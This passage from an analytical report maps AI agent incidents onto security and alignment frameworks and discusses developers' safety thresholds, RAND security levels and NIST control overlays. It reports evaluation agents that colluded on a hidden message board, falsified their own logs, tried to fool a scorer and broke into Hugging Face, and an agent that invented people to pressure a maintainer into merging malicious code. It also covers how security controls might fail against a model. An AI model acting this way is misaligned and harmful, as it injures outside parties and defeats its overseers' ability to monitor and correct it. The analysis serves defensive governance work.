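Logging an agent's reasoning only partly addresses scheming, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to an action, and a scheming model might write harmless explanations if it expected people to read them. The same guidance recommends human approval for decisions and advises against letting agents approved for low-risk tasks move on to riskier ones by themselves. These recommendations partly address power-seeking, whatever the agent's reason for it.

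For the longer term, the Five Eyes guidance points to methods from safety engineering, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers at MIT developed. An analyst using STPA examines how the parts of a system direct and constrain one another, and looks for dangerous outcomes that can arise even when every part works as designed. STPA suits the case of the cost-cutting agent well because the agent lowers the bill and the permission system works as configured, yet the agent deletes the backups because nobody gave it a reason to keep them.

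The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks are now emerging during development, before release. It wants to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements. A training standard could address a faulty goal before the agent breaks any limit, when an incident responder would still have nothing to investigate.

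## One incident described in each vocabulary

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. The case is a useful test of the frameworks because it was both a break-in, which security teams know how to describe, and an alignment failure.

### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The instructions allowed agents to use only the intended flaw, but some tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

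Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated in August for the evaluation organisation METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this unsanctioned message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

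According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used someone's account at a second, unnamed service, and took over software that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal. Elastic, a security vendor, cites Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was benchmark solutions in five datasets.

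The two main accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to generate correct flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed without attacking another company.

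METR's explanation of the motive is more convincing. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, and many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the scope. They also relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. A reader commenting on a repost, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, calls OpenAI's terms for access "extremely restrictive". The investigators state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

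### Five labels for the break-in

In the table below, "published" means an organisation has publicly applied the label to this case, and "inferred" means the classification rests only on the framework's definition.

| Label | Status | Access gained | Victim | Coordination | Motive | Absence of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident | Published by both companies | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
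| ATLAS tactics | Published in part by a vendor; the rest inferred | Yes | Only in a case study | No | Immediate aims only | No |
| OWASP ASI10, rogue agents | Inferred | No | No | Yes, as collusion | Yes, as reward hacking | Partly |
| MIT subdomain 7.1 | Inferred | No | No | No | Yes, in broad terms | Yes |
| SI control incident | Inferred | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

**Cybersecurity incident.** Hugging Face and OpenAI both called the break-in a security incident. It easily meets NIST's definition, since the agents read private data without authorization. The label would be just as accurate if a criminal gang had broken in. It suited Hugging Face in the first few days, when the company had to lock the intruders out whoever they were. It was less useful to OpenAI, which had to find out why its agents did this and whether they would do it again.

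**ATLAS tactics.** Deepwatch, a security company, published a table mapping the attack to MITRE's two catalogues. The first entry lists a malicious dataset under the tactic "Initial Access". Deepwatch also names an "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, a term analysts normally use for the activity of one group of attackers. An AI system can therefore fill the adversary's role in practice, though MITRE's own entries haven't put one in that role.

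Other tactics are easy to assign, including Credential Access, Privilege Escalation and Exfiltration (all inferred). They describe the agents' goal at each step, but not their overall purpose. An analyst seeing only the tactics would probably conclude that the agents were after private data. Deepwatch's entry is also written in the singular, so it doesn't show that hundreds of agents divided up the work.

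"Defense Evasion" would be the most misleading tactic to apply here. The agents developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them from small tests. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents said they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not a security team or any other person.

**OWASP ASI10**, the entry on rogue agents, lists both reward hacking and collusion, so it records more about why the agents attacked than the security labels do. But it doesn't record the victim or the access gained, so an agent that gamed its score inside the sandbox could receive the same code as one that broke into another company. OWASP's wording, "malicious or compromised", also fits badly, because these agents were trying to pass a test and no outsider had compromised them.

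**MIT subdomain 7.1** covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals or values. This description fits the incident but is very broad. Coordination between agents falls under a separate subdomain on multi-agent risks. A smaller problem is that MIT also classifies risks by timing. A coder could choose "before deployment" because the attack happened during testing, but that would hide the part a released model played. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, while the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

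**SI control incident.** The break-in meets the federal definition because the agents broke explicit limits and neither their operator nor an outside attacker had told them to. But agents that found the message board got requests and assignments from other agents, and Wijk and colleagues think they may have treated these as instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions that "any adversarial source" directs. If an agent that organises an attack counts as such a source, most of the 700 agents were following instructions and only the organisers acted without them. The event would still qualify, because one agent is enough, but investigators could reasonably disagree about how many agents were responsible.

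Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies' guidance leaves victims exposed. This criticism is fair at least for classification, because the label "SI control incident" does not describe what Hugging Face lost.

However, a definition that doesn't require an outside victim can apply earlier. In late June, agents in another ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over the same internal service. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents began using a different flaw the next day. The June events would have met the agencies' definition, had it existed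 then. Treating them as a control incident would have given OpenAI a reason to ask why the agents sought access, as well as how they got it.

None of the five labels records these decisions by OpenAI's staff or the impossible tasks that led agents to look for another way to pass.

### Where the case is on record

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* collects 12 reports on the break-in and dates it to 11 July. The entry names both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. It doesn't display a category from any of the five vocabularies, so readers have to classify the case themselves before comparing it with similar ones. Its summary mentions that the models accessed test solutions, but not that they were trying to learn about the scorer.

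Neither MITRE nor OWASP appears to have recorded the case. OWASP does publish reports on AI security incidents, and SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes an earlier one that prominently features a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used AI tools. That breach is much easier to classify because it has a human adversary. If MITRE adds the Hugging Face break-in to ATLAS, it will have to decide whether to name OpenAI, the models or the agents as the actor.

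### The six alignment concepts in the incident

The break-in involved nearly all of the alignment concepts to some degree, though the evidence for some is weak:

| Concept | Evidence from the incident | Closest counterpart among the five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Strong: the agents tried to fool the scorer | Direct: ASI10 and MIT 7.1 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Possible: OpenAI thinks a habit of collaborating spread from training to settings where it was unwanted | Direct: MIT 7.1 |
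| Scheming | Limited: the agents planned to deceive a scorer, with little sign of hiding from people | Direct: ASI10 and MIT 7.1 |
| Evaluation awareness | Strong: the agents read the paper on ExploitGym and planned around its scoring | Direct: MIT 7.1 |
| Power-seeking | Strong: the agents collected credentials and administrator rights | Direct: MIT 7.1 |
| Loss of control | Temporary: OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after it had ended, then shut the models down | Partial: SI control incident |

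In an unusual form of evaluation awareness, these agents detected that they were in a test and behaved worse because of it, since they were aiming for a passing score. Of the five labels, only MIT's has a direct counterpart to this, but it describes a system that keeps appearing aligned during an evaluation.

### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

A second incident later that month involved no escape. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks, and had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

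In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and the agents didn't try to break out of the sandbox.

The labels still apply, but less comfortably:

- **Cybersecurity incident (published):** AISI declared a security incident. Because the serious attempts failed, the fit with NIST's definition depends on its wording about imminent threats and violations of acceptable use policies. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.
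- **ATLAS tactics (inferred):** False identities fit "Resource Development", and the malicious code fits an attempt at "Initial Access". The agent planned several steps ahead, as ATLAS expects of an adversary.
- **OWASP ASI10 (inferred):** The agent's deception fits the entry, but whether it exceeded its authorised scope depends on what AISI had authorised. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get past security.
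- **MIT subdomain 7.1 (inferred):** This depends on what the agent believed. A passage of AISI's technical report that Willison quotes calls it "uncertain" how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.
- **SI control incident (inferred):** The event qualifies only because the definition includes "implicit" limits. The agents had permission to use the internet, and the sandbox held.

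The uncertainty about whether the agent thought the maintainer was a real person matters most for the MIT label. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in a simulation, it was mistaken about its situation, and its goals may not have conflicted with human values in the way 7.1 describes. The maintainer would have faced the same malicious code either way, but a developer would need to know which explanation was right, because teaching a model to check whether a target is real is different from teaching it not to deceive real people.

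Poor task design contributed here too. Some prompts wrongly implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But AISI found this didn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent acted the same way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

### Whether the agents had "gone rogue"

News coverage of both incidents often used the word "rogue", as in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The law firm Pinsent Masons put "going rogue" in quotation marks and noted that some commentators wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a publicity stunt.

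The main argument against the word is that the agents were only trying to finish their work. OpenAI said its models were trying to solve the evaluation. In late July, Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

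In METR's investigation, which came out a month later, Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. At least one agent declined, and a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* shows that it considered the activity malicious.

Some agents also seem to have been pursuing something besides their assigned tasks. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help others cheat. But OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate, so these agents may have believed that requests from other agents were part of the job.

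There is little evidence that the agents were rebelling against OpenAI or wanted to harm Hugging Face. The agent that had organised much of the cheating research on the message board did not lead the attack, and it appears to have lost interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no link between the company's systems and the ExploitGym targets.

The agents were rogue in the sense OWASP mostly uses, because they went beyond their authorised scope, even though they were trying to finish a task. They did not turn on their makers, which is what "rogue" popularly means. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of METR's investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot", which it can be even though the agents did not rebel.

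The word is also misleading in practice because it suggests that only a few agents were defective. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the models' training runs, in some cases because training had rewarded it. Removing the agents that organised the attack would have left the same tendencies in the rest.

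## Frontier safety thresholds and security levels

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish frameworks for responding as those models become more dangerous. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and specify stronger safeguards for each one. Some safeguards protect a model's weights from theft. Anthropic and Google describe how strong that protection should be using a scale from RAND, an American research institute, so their frameworks contain a small mapping from AI risks to security levels.

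### RAND's five security levels

Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid its developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined what it would take to prevent such a theft. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, outlines the method. The team identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. They then defined five security levels, each named for the attacker a developer could probably stop:

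| Level | Attacker | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Ordinary precautions, such as prompt software updates |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Access controls and monitoring across the company |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee | Rules that keep any one person from reaching the weights alone |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | Isolation of the weights and a better-protected data centre |
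| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Facilities and hardware that take years to plan |

The measures are only examples. Those for SL3 and SL4 come from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also adds a level, SL2+, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. At SL2+, a company might check the backgrounds of staff with sensitive access and keep an incident team on duty around the clock.

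Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of specific measures. It notes that RAND itself calls those lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Two companies could therefore both aim for SL3 but install quite different controls.

### The thresholds of three developers

For each threshold, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and, in a second column, those it thinks the whole industry should adopt but does not promise to adopt alone. The company argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development.

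Google's levels are recommendations too. It can accept a lower level if, for example, its security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability, with thresholds called High and Critical, and uses its own standards for safeguards instead of RAND levels. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

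| Developer | Threshold | Security level or standard | Has the developer reached it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's own "ASL-3" protections | It already applies these protections |
| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed to make novel ones | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 for the industry | Discussed in its risk reports |
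| Anthropic | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | None | Discussed in its risk reports |
| Anthropic | Automated research and development | Research into stronger security; roughly SL4 for the industry | Yes, from expected progress (November 2026) |
| Google | Help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | SL2+ | Assessed model by model |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness | No set level | Assessed model by model |
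| Google | Substantially faster AI progress | SL3 | Assessed model by model |
| Google | Full automation of AI research | SL4 | Assessed model by model |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | OpenAI's own standard | Yes, with Astra (September 2026) |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own standard | Assessed model by model |

The status of OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold can change quickly. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. In *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that its model Astra could, given the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

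These judgements depend on tests, so evaluation awareness can affect thresholds otherwise unrelated to alignment. If a model deliberately fails a test on biological weapons, its developer may conclude that the model is below the threshold and protect its weights less well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on weapons risks.

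### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", and it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest extended rate it has seen without much help from AI.
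2. The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research, so that continuing the trend would probably speed progress up further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain. A year of doubled progress would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

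On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a previous version of the filing, Anthropic had warned only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

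The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The determination doesn't oblige Anthropic to reach SL4, because that level is in the industry column and not in the company's own plan. Under that plan, Anthropic will fund ambitious research projects on security, keep logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong safety case, but such evidence is hard to imagine in the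 current race.

It is also somewhat unclear whether any particular model triggers a separate rule on outside review. The rule requires this review for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross the automated research threshold. Anthropic has now decided that the company has met the threshold but that its newest released model has not.

### From one threshold to named controls

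Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is the easiest to trace to specific controls, because it leads to the protections for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on the company's own scale. Anthropic's public log of policy changes includes a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 security controls from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026).

The list has no SP 800-53 numbers. The following matches rest on a comparison with the wording of NIST's controls:

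| Anthropic's planned measure | Similar control in SP 800-53 | How it hinders a thief |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person authorises access to the weights | AC-3(2), dual authorisation | A bribed employee needs an accomplice |
| Access is temporary and carries the fewest permissions | AC-6, least privilege | A stolen account soon stops working |
| Security logs go to one central system | AU-6, audit record review | Staff can connect small signs of an intrusion |
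| Fake model weights serve as bait | SC-26, decoys | An intruder who takes them sets off an alarm |
| Specialists sweep offices for listening devices | RA-6, technical surveillance countermeasures survey | A spy can't overhear passwords or plans |

Most of these pairs are "intersects with" in IR 8477's notation. SC-26, for example, covers decoys of any kind, while Anthropic's measure covers fake model weights in particular but also includes studying the attackers' tactics. A company that already uses decoys for other purposes would still have to make convincing fake weights.

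The threshold determines how much security the model gets, but the kind of security depends on who is likely to try to steal it. None of the five measures is specific to chemistry or biology, and a company would use much the same ones to protect a valuable model with no capabilities in either field.

In May 2025, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the list of potential thieves that its ASL-3 security standard must protect against. It reasoned that the main danger at this threshold was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone finding a general way around the model's refusals than from one of a few capable employees stealing the model.

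### Translating SL5 into SP 800-53

A separate project, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, is translating RAND's highest level into NIST's controls. The standard is an overlay, a document that specifies changes to an existing set of controls, so an organisation that already uses SP 800-53 can see what SL5 adds or changes without rereading the old requirements. Its physical requirements draw on US intelligence rules for secure rooms, and its requirements for hardware suppliers draw on another NIST publication.

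Its first revision concentrates on measures that a company must plan years in advance, such as building a facility or buying specialised hardware. This is a sensible place to start because a developer can tighten access permissions in a week but can't change a data centre's distance from the road once it is built.

It also means the overlay is far from complete. SL5 requires many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. The main baseline is Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle information classified as secret. The project has postponed mapping these baselines in detail until later revisions.

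A related website, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, also starts from IL6, which combines four sets of requirements and has a rule of precedence for conflicts between them. The catalogue changes some of IL6's control selections and adds new controls. Users can choose further overlays for additional security needs.

The catalogue changes some of IL6's selections as well as adding to them, so SL5 is not necessarily a superset of IL6. A cloud company with IL6 approval would have a good start on SL5, but it would have to check each control, including whether it serves the same purpose. Rules for classified documents mainly keep secrets from people who lack clearance, while a developer has to protect weights that its own systems use constantly to answer requests.

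RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It lists 44 ways to attack and sets out five cumulative levels of its own. Unlike weights, which are files, an insight can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such leaks matter at thresholds for automated research, where a rival might learn as much from the way a company organises its AI researchers as from any single model.

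### Where misalignment thresholds lead

Thresholds for automated research lead to a security level, unlike those for misalignment and stealth, which lead to other safeguards. Google sets SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and SL4 for those that can fully automate its research teams. It does so because anyone who stole such a model would have unrestricted access to it and could use it to build more powerful ones, perhaps before the rest of the world could prepare.

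Google chose only SL3 for the lower threshold partly because it expects the acceleration to come from many models built into a company's way of working. Someone who stole one set of weights would gain only part of that acceleration.

Google has a separate threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this threshold if its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google requires adequate security for such a model but doesn't specify a level. It periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including from use inside the company. If that risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

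Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI has no RAND level even in the industry column. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, such as those that help train their own successors. Developers should make a strong argument that such systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely and that nobody can reverse. At first, they might argue simply that the system isn't capable enough. Later, they would probably need some combination of the following:

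- Internal restrictions and code review that limit the opportunities for sabotage.
- Tests showing that the system can't commit sabotage without anyone noticing.
- Monitoring of what the system does inside the company.
- Evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or manipulate people.

This division is sound. Suppose a model that helps to develop its successor secretly weakens the successor's safety tests, working on the company's own computers with access the company gave it. The sabotage would succeed even if a state's best hackers couldn't copy a single file from the data centre. Anthropic made the same point in 2025 about an earlier threshold for AI research. The risks there involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within, and Anthropic wrote that they "generally do not depend on model weight theft".

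*Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, leaves out openly released models because they are a different situation. Once a developer has published a model's weights, they no longer need protection from theft, but any misgeneralised goal remains in every copy.

SL4 still matters to a developer with a misaligned model, because a thief could remove any safeguards restraining it. But a company that reported its progress on AI safety only as a security level would leave out its defences against the model itself. Anthropic avoids this mistake in its guidance on automated research, where it recommends separate arguments about outsiders who might misuse or steal a model, malicious employees, and AI systems that might cause catastrophic harm on their own.

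The third argument may be the hardest to make. By that stage, AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and be good at hiding evidence. Anthropic therefore advises developers to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. A security team can ask an outside firm to try to steal the weights and learn something if it fails, but no equally convincing test exists for whether a capable model has been honest about itself.

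OpenAI's recent safeguards also deal with misalignment mostly through the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model internally. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead.

### A model that copies its own weights

Weight security helps against one alignment failure, a model trying to copy its own weights to an outside server. A limit on outgoing data will stop the transfer whether an attacker or the model started it. Google notes that its security measures also protect against a model exfiltrating itself. It acknowledges that RAND's security levels were not specifically designed for the risks of automated research and misalignment, but uses them because it knows of no better reference.

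Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists model weight security in its chapter on misalignment, as one of several ways to block harmful actions, alongside sandboxes and reviews of proposed code changes.

Anthropic's planned ASL-3 controls would not all work equally well against a model:

- **Dual authorisation** works if the people who approve access are independent of the model. It is weaker if they routinely rely on the model's own summary of each request.
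- **Least privilege** limits the accounts that the model can use as an agent. However, the computers that run a model must hold its weights, so a model that took over one of those machines might not need anyone's account.
- **Central logs** help if the model can't change them and isn't the only one reading them.
- **Fake weights** might catch a model as easily as a person. But a model that can recognise a test might also recognise the bait.
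- **Sweeps for listening devices** would do nothing.

The levels also assume that a developer knows roughly how capable its attackers are. SL3 might be enough against the criminals who want to steal a particular model but not against the model itself, which could know the company's software better than any criminal does. This is a particular concern when the model has reached a critical threshold for hacking. Developers would be safer choosing a level that accounts for the model as a possible attacker, as well as for anyone who might want to steal it.

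The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, and reaching it automatically triggered higher safety standards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. The company had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify ASL-3 protections. The change removed the clearest link in any of these frameworks between an alignment failure and a security standard.

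### Loss of control in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with loss of control more directly. Companies following its safety and security chapter must assess loss of control as one of four systemic risks, along with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which corresponds directly to the alignment concept. It mentions misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources.

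The code's security commitments require companies to decide which attackers they are defending against, including insiders. The code counts models that exfiltrate themselves or commit sabotage as insider threats. Including sabotage extends security beyond the theft of weights, so a company could not meet this part of the code just by making its data centre harder to break into.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. The framework covers the same four risks and has a separate chapter on security. The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as the foundation of its approach, does not include loss of control among its three tracked categories, so the law seems to have given the risk more prominence than the company had.

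The developers' thresholds and RAND's levels correspond to the six alignment concepts as follows:

| Concept | Developers' thresholds | RAND's security levels |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | None | None |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Partial: training that inadvertently directs a model towards sabotage (Anthropic) | None |
| Scheming | Partial: the ability to evade oversight (Google) | None |
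| Evaluation awareness | Partial: situational awareness (Google) | None |
| Power-seeking | Partial: undermining human control (Google) | Partial: a model that takes its own weights |
| Loss of control | Direct: a risk tier of that name (OpenAI) | Partial: a model that escapes by copying its weights |

Most threshold entries are only partial because a threshold measures what a model can do, while scheming and power-seeking are things it does. A very capable honest model could reach Google's stealth threshold, while a less capable model that already hides its mistakes could stay below it. A developer can use the threshold to decide when to start looking for misalignment, but still has to find out whether the model is misaligned.

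## Alignment failures compared with security control catalogues

If a developer suspects its model is misaligned, its security team would probably look for safeguards first in SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue. NIST designed the catalogue's security controls to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and information. Some of them also restrain a misaligned agent, because they limit what any process can do, regardless of intent.

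### How SP 800-53 is organised

Each of the catalogue's twenty families has a two-letter code, such as AC for access control or SI for system and information integrity. A family contains numbered base controls, many of which have enhancements that add a function or make them stronger. For example, AC-6 is the base control for least privilege, and its enhancement AC-6(9) requires an organisation to log the use of privileged functions. An organisation that selects an enhancement normally has to implement the base control too. Controls and enhancements are not numbered in order of strength or priority.

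Many controls also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. SI-4 (system monitoring) requires an organisation to monitor for attacks according to objectives it writes itself. A company could include detecting when an agent changes its own permissions. But according to NIST, assessors judge a control against the completed text, so a company that never considered agents could pass without that objective.

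US federal agencies must use the catalogue for most of their systems, and other organisations may. They usually start from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls, and adapt it to their needs. An overlay, like the one for SL5, is a set of such adaptations for a particular technology or setting.

### What a control takes for granted

Most technical controls depend on three things, although NIST doesn't list them as conditions. In the case of AC-6, they are:

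- **A stated policy:** someone has decided what access each task needs.
- **An identified subject:** the organisation can tell which user or process took an action.
- **An observable violation:** an attempt to exceed the permitted access fails or leaves a trace.

Least privilege can work for an AI agent much as it does for an employee. Suppose an agent whose job is to tidy one folder tries to make itself an administrator. The policy forbids this, the agent's own account identifies it, and the log records the attempt.

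The pattern does not hold if nobody wrote a rule against a harmful shortcut, or if the agent's behaviour looks normal until circumstances change. A hundred agents sharing one account is a more ordinary problem, which the company can fix by giving each agent its own account.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is developing overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, records that it changed its name on 20 October 2026 to follow the executive order on "super intelligence". The abbreviation went from COSAiS to COSIS. In an outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) set out a series of five reports:

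| Report | Subject | What NIST had released by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Part of the January outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Part of the January outline |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Description in the concept paper |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Description in the concept paper |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and multiple agents | Description in the concept paper |

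NIST plans to cover agents last. It intended to publish full drafts of the first two reports by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In October the project's page still listed only the concept paper and the outline. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST describes them as a starting point for organisations that already manage cybersecurity risk.

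No agent overlay is therefore available to assess yet, but its planned scope is public. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes agent systems as able to make decisions and act with limited human supervision "to achieve complex goals". In multi-agent systems, the agents also coordinate their actions. All the overlays focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. An agent could pursue the wrong goal without compromising any of these properties.

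In the January outline, NIST chooses controls by mapping the attacks in its machine learning taxonomy to SP 800-53, identifying the controls an organisation should already have, and adapting the rest to the use case. All eleven worked examples end with the identifier of at least one attack. If NIST uses the same method for agents, it will have no identifier to start from when a failure involves no attacker.

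The outline concerns predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so it is only indirect evidence about the agent overlay. Even so, three of its examples are relevant:

- **AC-6, least privilege:** NIST explicitly extends this to AI agents and suggests separate identities for training pipelines and monitoring agents. That would help investigators tell agents apart. The stated purpose, however, is to ensure that only authorised people can use the model.
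- **SI-4(2), automated monitoring:** The tools look for model responses outside the expected range, which NIST treats as a possible sign that an attacker is extracting information. A misaligned model might set off the same alert, and an analyst who followed the outline would start looking for an intruder.
- **SC-5(3), detecting denial of service:** NIST warns that a model could overload its own system through uncontrolled rounds of updating. This failure needs no attacker, but the example still carries an attack identifier.

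NIST could go further in later drafts. It asked reviewers to point out gaps, including any that call for controls SP 800-53 doesn't have.

### Power-seeking and least privilege

MITRE's SAFE-AI starts from threats and identifies the controls that apply to them. The comparisons here start from the six alignment failures and identify which cases each control would prevent or reveal. They are inferences from the wording of the controls, because NIST doesn't pair its controls with these concepts.

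Least privilege is the closest match for power-seeking. Several enhancements of AC-6 would restrain the agent with the job of tidying a folder:

| Enhancement | What the organisation does | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6(7) | Regularly reviews whether users still need their privileges | Removes access left over from an earlier task |
| AC-6(8) | Stops chosen software from running with more privileges than the person using it | Keeps a junior employee's agent from acting as an administrator |
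| AC-6(9) | Logs the use of privileged functions | Leaves a record if the agent creates an account |
| AC-6(10) | Stops ordinary users from running privileged functions | Blocks the agent from disabling security controls |

These measures don't depend on the agent's motive. NIST's discussion of AC-6(9) mentions unintentional misuse by authorised users as well as intentional misuse, so a security team could act on the log without first deciding whether the agent meant harm.

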